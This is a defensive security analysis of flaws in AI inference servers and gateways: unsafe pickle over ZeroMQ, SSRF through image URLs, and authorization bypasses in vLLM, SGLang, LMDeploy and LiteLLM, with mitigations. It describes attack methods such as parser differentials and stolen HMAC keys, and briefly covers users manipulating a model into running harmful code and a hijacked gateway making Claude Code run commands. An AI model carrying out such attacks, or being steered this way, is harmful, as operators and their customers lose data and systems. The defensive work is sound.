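PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that the distributed features are for internal communication only. They have no authorisation or encryption, accept connections from anywhere, and run the work they receive without checking it, so anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the same privileges as the user who started PyTorch. The policy adds that the developers do not regard any of this as a vulnerability.

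An operator may rely on these features without knowing it. According to vLLM, the server can open a TCPStore even when it runs on a single machine, and by default the store accepts connections from every network the machine is connected to. Someone who installed vLLM on one computer would have little reason to read a policy about distributed computing.

The main test of the policy came in June 2024, when the bug-reporting platform huntr issued CVE-2024-5480 for PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) framework, which lets one worker ask another to run a function. A worker could make the machine in charge of the job run any function, including one that runs arbitrary text as Python code. The CVE listed versions before 2.2.2 as affected, which implied that 2.2.2 contained a fix.

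Salvatore Bonaccorso, a Debian Linux developer, looked through PyTorch's changes up to version 2.2.2 and could not identify the fix. PyTorch's developers disputed the report. On 1 October 2024, Bonaccorso (2024) closed Debian's own entry as a "non-issue" in *Bug#1072969* and hoped that the CVE would be rejected. NVD's *CVE-2024-5480* records that huntr rejected it the next day.

Because CVE-2024-5480 was rejected, operators have no patch to look for, and RPC still runs the functions it receives, as its designers intended. huntr published a similar report, CVE-2024-7804, with a severity score of 9.8, on 20 March 2025 and had rejected it by 1 April, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804*. A third CVE, for much the same behaviour, has not been rejected. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* marks every packaged version of PyTorch as vulnerable, but rates the issue unimportant and notes that the CVE should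 probably be rejected, as CVE-2024-5480 was.

Ray's developers made nearly the same argument about CVE-2023-48022, but that CVE has not been rejected. The two cases are hard to distinguish in principle. Rejecting the PyTorch reports was reasonable, since RPC, like Ray, is meant to run code on other machines. But a rejected CVE drops out of scanners and search results, so an operator who hasn't read PyTorch's policy is less likely to learn about the danger.

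### CVE-2025-47277: a private address and an open door

Servers in a data centre often have several network interfaces, each connected to a different network. One might connect to the other GPU machines and another to the internet. A program that waits for connections can listen on one interface or on all of them.

vLLM can spread its work so that one machine computes a KV cache and another uses it. An experimental component called PyNcclPipe moved the cache between them, with tensors travelling from GPU to GPU and pickled control messages travelling separately. vLLM's developers knew that strangers must not reach this channel. They provided a setting, `--kv-ip`, in which the operator named the machine's private address, and they intended the channel to be available only there.

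vLLM passed the address on to PyTorch's TCPStore, which used it only to tell workers where to connect. The store itself listened on every interface, whatever address the operator had given. NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail* describes this as PyTorch's default and intentional behaviour.

Suppose a machine has the private address 10.0.0.5 and the public address 203.0.113.7, and the operator enters the private one. The other workers connect to 10.0.0.5 and the caches arrive, but a stranger can reach the same store by connecting to the same port at 203.0.113.7, and can send it a pickled object. Testing the transfers wouldn't reveal this, so the operator would have to list the machine's open ports or try to connect from outside.

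Three parties, including a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, reported the flaw independently, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026). One of them reported it privately to PyTorch's developers, who replied that the behaviour was intentional. vLLM's developers then worked around it by making the store listen only on the address that the operator specifies, starting in version 0.8.5.

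Judgements of the severity differ widely. OSV's record gives a score of 9.8, while Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates the flaw as moderate. Red Hat points out that four conditions must hold at once:

- the operator runs V0, the older version of vLLM's engine;
- the version is between 0.6.5 and 0.8.4 and uses PyNcclPipe;
- the machine is connected to some network besides the isolated one;
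- the operator relies on `--kv-ip` to keep other networks out.

Both ratings make sense, because the high score reflects the harm to an operator who meets all four conditions, while Red Hat's rating reflects how few of its customers would meet them. In Red Hat's own products, vLLM runs in containers with only one network interface, so choosing an interface could not have provided any isolation. Operators of those products need network policies instead.

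The fix restricted who could connect to the channel but did not change the pickled messages, which any machine on the private network could still send. PyTorch's default is also unchanged, so developers of other programs can make the same mistake with the TCPStore.

vLLM 0.8.5 also corrected a milder version of the problem. The main machine in a multi-machine deployment had published its ZeroMQ control messages on all interfaces. A stranger who connected would have received internal data of no real use, but could have slowed the server by opening many connections and never reading from them. vLLM picks the port for this channel at random, so a firewall rule that blocks one known port would not have helped. The rule has to name the machines that may connect.

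### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in six projects

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, called `recv_pyobj()` on a ZeroMQ socket that other machines could reach without authentication. Because `recv_pyobj()` unpickles whatever it receives, anyone who could connect could run code on the server. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, that October by replacing pickle with JSON.

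The researchers then found almost the same pattern in five other inference servers: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research system from Microsoft. They called the pattern ShadowMQ and blamed it on copied code.

There is good evidence that SGLang and Modular copied code from other projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular alternative to vLLM, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and its developers copied the unsafe unpickling too. Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve, Oligo mainly points to the similarity of the code.

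The evidence for a link back to Meta is weaker still. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes the Llama Stack flaw as the root cause of the others, but Oligo's account shows only that researchers found it first, not that vLLM's developers took the code from Meta. Both teams could have arrived at it separately, because pyzmq provides the unsafe function and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it. That possibility is more worrying for defenders, because tracing copied files would not find every case.

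Oligo also searched the internet for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens, and found thousands of exposed sockets. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But the total is a poor measure of how many AI servers are vulnerable, because many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and an exposed socket is vulnerable to this attack only if the program behind it unpickles what it receives. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max but did not report any by criminals.

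### Why vLLM left its old engine alone

vLLM's share of ShadowMQ is CVE-2025-30165. It affects deployments that use the V0 engine and split each layer of a model across several machines. The main machine publishes control messages, and the secondary machines connect to it and unpickle whatever it sends.

Because the secondary machines connect to the main one, an attacker cannot simply connect to a secondary machine and send it a message. The attacker must control the main machine or redirect traffic on the local network so that the secondary machines connect to an impostor. The flaw scores 8.0, with a vector that requires access to an adjacent network and an ordinary account. It is mainly useful for spreading an attack from one compromised machine to many others.

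vLLM's developers decided against a repair. Their reasons appear in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026): V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the fix would have required fairly invasive changes, and they did not expect many people to run this arrangement. They advised anyone who did to use a secure network.

That was a defensible use of the developers' time because the engine was already being phased out, but it left some operators exposed. People often stay on an old engine because a model or a piece of hardware depends on it. OSV's entry could also mislead them, since its text says there will be no fix while its list of versions marks 0.10.0 as fixed, without explaining what changed.

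The newer V1 engine handles many messages with msgpack, a compact binary format that, like JSON, describes only data. According to vLLM's *serial utils* code, V1 rejects pickled content in these messages unless the operator turns on a setting with "allow insecure serialization" in its name. However, in June 2026 the message queue in vLLM's source code still unpickled what it received from other machines. By then the main machine published on a single address, which keeps out outsiders on other networks, but a secondary machine that uses this queue still has to trust the main one completely.

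### SGLang: one socket after another

Oligo reported in November 2025 that SGLang's developers had acknowledged its findings but that their fixes were incomplete. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca found two more places where SGLang unpickled messages without checking who sent them. CVE-2026-3059 was in the component that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060 was in a feature that lets separate machines process images and text. Both have a CVSS score of 9.8. Neither affected servers that handled only text in the default configuration.

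The image generator opened its ZeroMQ socket automatically and listened on every interface. SGLang had a setting for the socket's address, but the code ignored it. Like vLLM's `--kv-ip`, the setting appeared to restrict access but did not.

Stepansky reported the flaws to SGLang's maintainers and to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The maintainers did not reply, and Orca published its findings in March with no patch available. It knew of no real attacks then. It also counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that loaded pickles, which suggested that fixing two of them would not be enough.

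A contributor then proposed a quick fix, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026). As first proposed, it kept pickle but checked each function named in a message against lists of permitted and forbidden functions. Another developer objected that attackers would always find ways around such lists, however often they were extended, and the contributor agreed. The version that SGLang merged on 27 March used the restricted loader only for CVE-2026-3989, a flaw in a script that replays crash records from files, and left the two network flaws for later work.

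CERT/CC and GitLab's vulnerability database both list version 0.5.10 as the fix for CVE-2026-3059. GitLab cites the March change as a reference, but that change postponed the fix. A later change may well have completed it before the release. Blocking the port is still wiser than relying on the version number.

In May CERT/CC published three more flaws, found by a security group called Antiproof. One of them, CVE-2026-7301, involved a different socket in the image generator that also passed incoming data straight to pickle. According to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the code listened only on the local machine by default, but every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide set it to listen on all interfaces. Another, CVE-2026-7304, could be exploited without access to an internal socket. An optional feature let users attach their own code for adjusting the model's choice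 of words, and the server used a relative of pickle to load that code from ordinary generation requests. The feature was off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommended it for two well-known models.

CERT/CC notified the maintainers on 2 April and had received no statement by 18 May, according to Cullen (2026). *CVE-2026-7301*, an entry in the security company Kodem's database, lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 as affected and gives no fixed version.

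The objection to the restricted loader proved correct in July, when CERT/CC (2026) published CVE-2026-15969. An attacker without an account could bypass the loader because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete. CVE-2026-14890, published the same month, involved a socket in a backup system for models that SGLang divides among several GPUs. *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw with a score of 9.1. CERT/CC noted that it closely resembled the flaws from May.

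| Project and flaw | Change | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | JSON replaced pickle | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM cache transfer, CVE-2025-47277 | The store listens on one address | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| vLLM V0 engine, CVE-2025-30165 | V1 became the default engine | Developers declined to repair V0 |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | A keyed checksum protects messages | Fixed in 0.18.2 |
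| Modular Max, CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack replaced pickle | Fixed by November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve, no CVE | None | Unpatched in November 2025 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Follow-up to the March change | Listed as fixed in 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 | None listed | No fixed version up to 0.5.12 |

### Changing the format or checking the sender

Meta and Modular switched their messages to JSON and msgpack. Neither format lets a message specify a function to call, so the change removes the flaw no matter who sends the message.

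The change takes work because neither format has a built-in way to represent a tensor. vLLM's developers wrote their own encoder, which places small arrays inside the message and sends larger ones separately. Developers in a hurry may be tempted to keep pickle as a fallback for anything the new format cannot handle. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang, for example, tried msgpack first and used pickle if that failed. Orca pointed out that an attacker could reach pickle by sending a message that was not valid msgpack. The patch was safe enough as a temporary measure only because it also restricted the socket to the local machine.

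NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM instead checks the sender with an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key. The sender combines the key *K* with the message *m* to produce a short tag, *t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*), and sends *m* and *t* together. The receiver, which has the same key, recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a message of their own. The receiver has to check the tag before it unpickles the message, because unpickling can run code.

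SGLang's developers debated whether to add an HMAC or switch to msgpack. The case for an HMAC was that they could add it around every existing send and receive function without redesigning the messages. One developer believed it would solve the problem at its root, because an attacker would first have to read the key. The contributor who had proposed the restricted loader preferred msgpack, which prevents messages from carrying code, and noted that an HMAC would require a system for creating, distributing and replacing keys.

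An example shows how the two differ. An operator runs one large model on eight machines. When the server starts, it generates a key and passes it to all eight in an environment variable, which is how an SGLang developer understood TensorRT-LLM to work. A poisoned library then runs on machine 3.

1. The library's code runs as the same user as the worker, so it can read the worker's environment variables, including the key.
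2. It prepares a pickled message that names a harmful function, and calculates the correct tag for it.
3. Machine 5 receives the message, calculates the tag and finds that it matches.
4. Machine 5 unpickles the message, and the harmful function runs.

The attacker can repeat this with the other six machines. The HMAC worked as designed, since the message came from a holder of the key. Giving each machine its own key would help the operator trace the message and shut out machine 3, but only after machine 5 had run the code.

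If the eight machines used msgpack, the attacker on machine 3 could send machine 5 only data, and would need another bug in machine 5's software to run code there. Machine 5 would still have to check the values before using them, because a false request number might send an answer to the wrong customer, and a false tensor size might crash the worker.

A data-only format such as msgpack still needs authentication, because a stranger who could connect to an unauthenticated socket might insert false work or disrupt real requests. The format keeps messages from running as code, and an HMAC lets workers reject messages from anyone without the key, so new software has little reason not to use both. For an older program with dozens of pickle calls, adding an HMAC is probably a better emergency fix than changing the format, as long as the operator assumes that an attacker who captures one machine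 can capture every machine that shares its key.

### What the checks cost

PyTorch's developers say they left out authorisation for performance reasons, but their policy contains no measurements. The best figures in these cases come from the debate over SGLang's restricted loader, where the contributor timed 100,000 loads of each of four messages. The checks raised the load time from 189 to 512 nanoseconds for a 31-byte message, and from 11,122 to 11,580 nanoseconds for a list of 1,000 numbers.

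The extra time was between about 300 and 500 nanoseconds per message, regardless of the message's size. A network round trip between machines takes about a millisecond, by the contributor's estimate, so 500 nanoseconds would add about 0.05%. The test did not measure an HMAC, msgpack or encryption. Its result does not apply directly to an HMAC, which takes longer to compute for longer messages.

The performance argument against securing traffic between workers seems much stronger for tensors than for control messages, because encrypting gigabytes of numbers at every training step could slow a job noticeably. Control messages are small, and they are the ones that can run code. A developer could authenticate those and leave the tensors unprotected, accepting that an intruder on the network might read or alter the tensors.

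### Encryption, interfaces and separate networks

An HMAC does not encrypt a message, so someone who can listen to the traffic can still read it. They may also be able to record a valid message and resend it later, unless the program numbers its messages. vLLM does not itself encrypt traffic between machines. For operators who must encrypt data in transit, its guidance suggests running a helper program beside each server that uses mutual TLS, in which both machines prove their identity with certificates. It also suggests IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines below the level of the application. The guidance gives no figures for the overhead of either.

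Mutual TLS also blocks outsiders, because they have no certificate. It does not stop machine 3 in the example above, which has a genuine certificate as well as a genuine key.

Listening on only one interface takes almost no effort and would have kept outsiders from reaching several of these flaws. vLLM advises operators to set its host address explicitly. Both vLLM and SGLang have had address settings that did not work, so operators should then test the setting by trying to connect from a machine that should be refused.

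The private interface protects workers only if the other machines on that network can be trusted. If a bank and a clinic each run their own vLLM cluster on the same private network, the bank's machines may be able to reach the clinic's workers. Each tenant's workers need a separate network, or firewall rules that accept connections only from that tenant's other workers. vLLM's general advice is to block every incoming connection except those to the port for user requests, and to open the internal ports only to trusted machines.

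One of SGLang's maintainers argued during the March review that the flaws' severity scores were too high, because operators usually run inference servers on guarded private networks. This is surely true of many companies, but AI services increasingly run code inside those networks for people outside them. vLLM, for example, has an optional tool that lets a model write and run Python in a container that has no network isolation by default. vLLM's developers warn that a user could manipulate the model into writing harmful code, which might then reach PyTorch's internal ports from inside the network. An operator who offers such a tool should block its container from reaching the workers.

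Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get through. Orca recommends watching for connections to the ZeroMQ port from unfamiliar addresses, and for inference servers that start a command shell or a download program, which they would rarely need to do in normal service.

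## LMDeploy, vLLM and LiteLLM: user-supplied URLs and unprotected control endpoints

A firewall around the workers must still leave one port open for customers' requests. Researchers have found serious flaws reachable through that port in LMDeploy, vLLM and LiteLLM. Some let users make the server fetch a web address of their choice from inside the operator's network, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Others let a customer, or even a stranger, run commands meant only for administrators.

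### Why a server fetches addresses that users choose

Many inference servers copy the request format of OpenAI's chat interface so that customers can change servers without rewriting their software. In this format, a question about an image can include the image's URL instead of the image itself. The model cannot open a URL, so the server downloads the file and converts it to numbers before the model runs. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests therefore does not prevent the download.

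The user has limited control over the download. An image loader normally sends a plain GET request, without headers or instructions from the user, and passes the reply to a decoder that usually rejects anything except an image. But an error message or a delay can still reveal whether a service answered, and some internal services may perform an action in response to a GET request.

vLLM also accepts media embedded in the request itself. An operator whose customers can all send files that way could refuse links altogether, which would remove the problem at the cost of larger requests.

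### The attack on an LMDeploy honeypot

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a toolkit for serving language models, including ones that accept images. Its image loader checked only that an address began with "http" before fetching it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), LMDeploy also listened on every network interface and required no API key by default, so outsiders could exploit the flaw without credentials. Igor Stepansky of Orca, who also found two of the SGLang flaws, discovered this one, CVE-2026-33626. Version 0.12.3 added an address check.

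GitHub published the flaw in its main advisory database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. The security company Sysdig then set up a honeypot running a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack arrived at 03:35 the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes.

| Time (UTC) | Target | What the attacker could have gained |
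|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | The cloud's metadata service | Credentials for the operator's cloud account |
| 03:37 | Redis, a data store, on the same machine | Confirmation that it was running |
| 03:41 | An outside address that the attacker could watch | Proof that the server fetched whatever it received |
| 03:41 | LMDeploy's own list of its functions | Names of further commands to try |
| 03:42 | A command that disconnects another machine in the cluster | Disruption of other users' requests |
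| 03:43 | A second web service, a MySQL database and a web server on the same machine | A fuller map of what was running |

The attacker appears to have used the image loader only to explore the network. The targets were well chosen for AI services, since Sysdig finds that operators often run Redis for cached prompts and a database for usage records alongside the inference server.

The attacker may have had three and a half days to prepare, rather than 12 hours and 31 minutes, because LMDeploy's developers had already published the advisory on their own project page on 18 April. The first attack could also have come earlier, since the honeypot did not exist until after 21 April and Sysdig might not have noticed an attack on a real server. A company that installs updates monthly would have been too slow in either case.

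No attack code was public at the time. Sysdig suggests that a language model could have written the attack from the advisory, which identified the file, the setting and the missing check. That is plausible, but the honeypot recorded only the requests, which don't show how the attack was written, and the flaw is simple enough for a person to exploit by hand.

A honeypot observation proves that somebody had attacked by a certain time and what they tried to reach, but not that any real operator lost data. One session also cannot show how common the attacks were. All the requests came from a single address in Hong Kong, which may have been a rented machine or a relay, so the address is weak evidence of who was responsible.

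The session also did not show that an attacker could have obtained the credentials. According to OSV's record, they would come back in the reply, but the demonstration it describes only showed the server contacting an address the tester had chosen. The metadata service replies in text, which an image decoder would normally reject, so a real theft would probably depend on how much of the reply LMDeploy included in its answer or error message.

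The flaw was not in CISA's KEV catalogue when Sysdig published its findings on 22 April, the day of the attack, although honeypot attacks count as evidence for a listing.

### vLLM's successive repairs

vLLM's developers had dealt with the same gap six months earlier. vLLM had a setting that limited which local files a user could load, but nothing limited the network addresses. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), the record of CVE-2025-6242, gives an example from llm-d, a system in which many vLLM servers share an internal network. An attacker could make one server call an internal management service and report false figures for KV cache use, which might cause llm-d to add or remove servers wrongly.

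The fix was an allowlist of sites that vLLM may download media from. It has no effect until the operator fills it in, so a scanner that compares version numbers will report the flaw as fixed in 0.11.0 even on a server that still fetches any address a user sends.

Operators who did use the allowlist were still exposed, because vLLM parsed each address twice, splitting it into parts such as the site's name and the path to a file. It parsed the address with one Python library to check the site's name against the list, then passed the original text to another library, which parsed it again for the download. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* explains that the two libraries follow different standards and treat backslashes differently. An attacker could therefore write an address that the first library parsed as a permitted site and the second as an internal machine. NVD published the flaw as *CVE-2026-24779*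 on 27 January 2026.

The developers changed the check to use the fetcher's parser. But vLLM has two download functions, one of which is asynchronous, so the server can do other work while a file downloads. The asynchronous function uses a different library with a third parser, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) shows that this parser also interpreted backslashes differently from the check. The fix therefore protected only the synchronous function, and the remaining flaw became CVE-2026-25960.

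vLLM's batch runner had another flaw, which did not involve parsing. The runner processes a whole file of requests at once, including requests to transcribe or translate recordings. It had a separate download function that never checked the allowlist, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026). An operator who had set the list could reasonably have assumed that it covered batch jobs, as it now does.

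| Flaw | Affected versions | What went wrong | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 | vLLM fetched any network address | 0.11.0, if the operator sets an allowlist |
| CVE-2026-24779 | Before 0.14.1 | The checker and fetcher parsed addresses differently | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-25960 | 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 | The asynchronous fetcher used a third parser | 0.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-34753 | 0.16.0 to before 0.19.0 | The batch runner skipped the check | 0.19.0 |

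It is not entirely clear when the January fix was released, because MITRE's *CVE-2026-25960* lists it in version 0.15.1, not 0.14.1. Operators can avoid this uncertainty by installing version 0.19.0 or later.

CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-25960 as of 10 March 2026. MITRE's record *CVE-2026-34753* has a similar note dated 7 April, but NVD had published that flaw only the day before, so the note offers little reassurance.

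### A safer way to check an address

These failures suggest a procedure that a developer can follow whenever a program has to fetch an address from a user:

1. Parse the address once, reject it if it is malformed, and compare the site's name with the allowlist if there is one.
2. Look up the numerical addresses behind the name, and refuse the request if any of them belongs to the server itself, a private network or the metadata service.
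3. Connect to a numerical address that has just passed the check, and build the request from the parts parsed in step 1.
4. If the site replies with a redirect, treat the new address as fresh input and return to step 1.

Parsing each URL once would have prevented both of vLLM's parser flaws. This is safer than looking for two parsers that always agree, since an update to either library could make them differ again.

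The program must check the address that a hostname resolves to, because the name's owner can point it to an internal machine, as in the DNS rebinding attack on Ray. It must then connect to the address it checked. The fix suggested in OSV's record for LMDeploy looks up the name and checks the result, but the download library then looks the name up again. An attacker who controls the site's DNS could return a public address for the check and an internal one for the download. The suggested code also looks up only IPv4 addresses, not IPv6.

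LMDeploy's developers left out step 4. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* reports that versions up to 0.14.0 checked the address in the user's request but not the addresses in any redirects that followed. An attacker could submit the address of a public website they controlled and have that site redirect the server to the metadata service. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) dates the disclosure to 21 July, so operators who had followed Sysdig's advice three months earlier to install 0.12.3 or later were still exposed.

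vLLM's batch runner adds a practical lesson, which is that every part of a program should download files through the same checked function. Otherwise each new feature needs its own copy of the check, and someone will eventually forget it.

Allowlists work best when the operator knows in advance which sites pictures will come from. A clinic that keeps all its scans in one storage service can allow only that site. A public chat service cannot list every site its users might share pictures from, so it must rely on the checks of numerical addresses and redirects. It could also download pictures on a separate machine that has no credentials and no route to the internal network. A mistake in the checks would then expose very little, though the operator would have another machine to maintain.

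### Outbound rules, IMDSv2 and narrow credentials

An operator can also limit the damage from outside the inference server, which is useful when the next parser flaw appears.

Firewalls can restrict outgoing as well as incoming connections. Sysdig recommends that inference servers connect only to their model storage and log collection service. This rule would have blocked the LMDeploy attacker's call to an outside address, but it would also stop the server from downloading customers' pictures from the web. Network rules also don't block connections that stay within the machine, and four of the six addresses the attacker asked LMDeploy to fetch were on the server itself.

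Firewall rules between internal machines are also difficult to write, because vLLM sometimes connects to neighbouring machines for legitimate reasons, and a firewall cannot easily tell those connections from ones that a user caused. OSV's record of the original vLLM flaw gives this as a reason for checking addresses inside vLLM rather than leaving this to llm-d.

Amazon's cloud offers a more specific defence for its metadata service. The original version of the service responds to any plain request, such as those a picture loader sends. The newer version, IMDSv2, requires software to obtain a temporary session token through a different type of web request and include that token in each later request, and a picture loader can't do either. Sysdig rates this as the most worthwhile single defence against flaws like LMDeploy's, but the operator has to switch off the original version, which otherwise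 keeps responding.

The operator can also set a hop limit of one, which stops the service's token replies from reaching containers on Docker's default network. A container that shares the host's network can still receive them. Containers that legitimately collect credentials this way will stop working until the operator supplies the credentials another way.

IMDSv2 protects only the metadata service, not Redis, databases or anything else on the network. It also does not stop an attacker who can run code on the server, since that code can request a token like any other program. vLLM's optional tool for running model-written Python carries this risk because its container may be able to reach the metadata service.

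Narrow machine credentials limit what an attacker can do after stealing them. Sysdig finds that GPU machines often have broad permissions, covering model files, training data and sometimes other cloud accounts. A server that runs one model may only need to read that model's files. If the operator grants nothing more, an attacker could still copy the weights, which may be the company's most valuable asset, but could not delete the training data or move into another account.

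Sysdig also recommends an alert whenever an inference process contacts the metadata service, a private address or its own machine, and expects none of this in normal operation. That expectation seems too optimistic for a large deployment. vLLM's workers constantly exchange messages over private addresses, and a server may use the metadata service to get credentials for loading its model. The alerts will need exceptions for known connections, or staff will soon ignore them.

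### Why vLLM's API key leaves some commands open

The LMDeploy attacker sent the disconnection command as an ordinary web request to a control endpoint, a server address that accepts requests to change how the server runs. LMDeploy required no authentication there by default. vLLM has similar endpoints, and its API key does not protect most of them.

vLLM decides whether to ask for the key by looking at the start of the path, the part of a web address after the server's name. Paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference` need a key, and the rest do not. The rule works for the OpenAI-style interface, which is under `/v1`, but vLLM also has endpoints with other names. One of them, `/invocations`, exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service and runs the same functions as the protected endpoints. A stranger can use it to run the model at the operator's expense. The scoring function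 needs a key at `/v1/score` and none at `/score`.

The open control endpoints let a caller pause the server, replace the model's weights, cancel other people's requests, or start adding and removing capacity. A development mode adds an endpoint that can run any method on the engine, and the vLLM project warns operators never to enable that mode in production. Third-party plugins can create more endpoints, which are open if their paths fall outside the three prefixes and the plugin doesn't provide its own authentication. vLLM can also accept requests through another protocol, gRPC, on a separate port that has no authentication.

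vLLM's guide does not always make clear which endpoints need a key. It lists `/inference/v1/generate` among those that do, and later among those an attacker could use without one. Operators should test this endpoint on the version they run.

A key can also give customers too much access. If an operator turns on dynamic loading of LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), any customer with a key can load and remove adapters through endpoints under `/v1`. vLLM's developers therefore tell operators to restrict these endpoints to trusted administrators by means other than the key.

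In June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed that an attacker could reach even the protected endpoints without the key. vLLM uses Starlette, a Python library for handling web requests. Every request contains a path and a Host header, which names the requested site. Starlette joined these into a full web address and parsed it, and vLLM's key check took the path from the result. The router, which chooses the function to run, took the path directly from the request. CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, explains that a malformed Host header could make the two paths differ. The key check would then find an unprotected path while the router ran a protected function.

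As with vLLM's image downloads, the mistake was that two pieces of code interpreted the same input differently. The security firm X41 D-Sec found it during an audit of vLLM and named the underlying Starlette flaw BadHost. The flaw affected far more than vLLM because FastAPI, LiteLLM and many other programs use Starlette. OSTIF, which managed the audit, recommends in *BADHOST* (2026) that every security check use the same path as the router.

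vLLM 0.22.0 and Starlette 1.0.1 contain repairs. OSTIF warns that container images often include their own copies of Starlette, so operators have to rebuild those as well.

Authentication in front of the application was not vulnerable. Anyscale (2026) told customers that BadHost could not bypass its hosted service's token check, which runs before a request reaches their code. Servers behind nginx, a common web server that rejects malformed Host headers, were also safe.

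### LiteLLM: customers with an administrator's powers

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from an organisation's applications to AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stores the organisation's keys for those providers and gives each user a separate key with limited permissions. An operator might well install it to get the authorisation rules that vLLM lacks, but LiteLLM's own rules have failed repeatedly.

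CVE-2026-42271 was in a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools, which models use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some MCP tools run as programs on the gateway itself. Two LiteLLM endpoints let an administrator try a tool before saving its settings, which include the command that starts it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that these endpoints checked for a valid key but not for the user's role. Anyone with an ordinary key could therefore run any command on the gateway.

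If a bank and a clinic shared that gateway, a junior employee at the bank could have taken the clinic's provider keys and read its prompts. That would have been a failure of authorisation, since the employee's key was valid. Version 1.83.7 restricts access to the endpoints to administrators.

CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue and gave federal civilian agencies until 22 June 2026 to deal with it, but no details of the attacks were public. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai had found that, with BadHost, the flaw could be exploited without a key. Their *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) gives the combination a CVSS score of 10.0, because any outsider who could reach an affected gateway could run commands on it. Nobody had confirmed that the attackers combined the two flaws.

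CVE-2026-35029 was a similar omission in LiteLLM. The endpoint that changes the gateway's settings while it runs did not check that the caller was an administrator. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers at Check Point found that an ordinary user could use it to make the gateway load malicious Python code from cloud storage. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* lists versions before 1.83.0 as affected, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 1.83.9 as the first safe version for this flaw and another that Check Point reported with it.

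LiteLLM checked permissions in two layers. The first decided which endpoints a user could call, and the second, inside each endpoint, decided what the user could do there. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how both layers failed. A user's key could include a list of permitted endpoints, meant to restrict the key, but one part of LiteLLM's code treated the list as granting extra permissions, and users could write the list for their own keys. Some of the endpoints they could then reach made no further check, because their programmers had assumed that only administrators could reach them. Another endpoint let users edit their own records, including their role.

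Obsidian reported these problems in February 2026, and LiteLLM's developers finished the repairs in version 1.83.14 in late April. The key flaw took three changes, because several endpoints could write to the same list and the developers had to find them all. Even with the checks repaired, LiteLLM's administrators can still register tools that run commands on the gateway, so operators should treat the role as full access to the machine.

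An attacker who controls the gateway can alter traffic as well as read it. Obsidian's researchers changed a model's replies before they reached Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and made the assistant run commands on a developer's computer. A flaw in one shared gateway can therefore expose the computers of every customer who sends an agent's requests through it.

LiteLLM has also had SSRF flaws that worked differently from those in image loaders. CVE-2026-59823 let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which contain the organisation's provider keys, to another server. The attacker benefits from the request itself and does not need to see an internal reply. Neither IMDSv2 nor a check for private addresses would help, because the attacker's server can have an ordinary public address. Outbound rules that permit only known AI providers would help a good deal. SentinelOne's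 *CVE-2026-84377* describes a later version of the problem, in which LiteLLM's checks missed addresses nested deeper in a request. The fixes are in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

Some LiteLLM operators have not taken the basic precaution of changing the default key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that nearly one in ten public gateways accepted it, according to the cloud security company Wiz. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz's honeypots also recorded attacks through another LiteLLM flaw, an authentication bypass in versions before 1.84.0.

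### A proxy that permits only named endpoints

vLLM's developers recommend placing the server behind a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives every request and decides whether to pass it on. The operator gives the proxy a short list of endpoints that customers need, and the proxy refuses everything else. For a simple chat service, the list might contain only `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models`.

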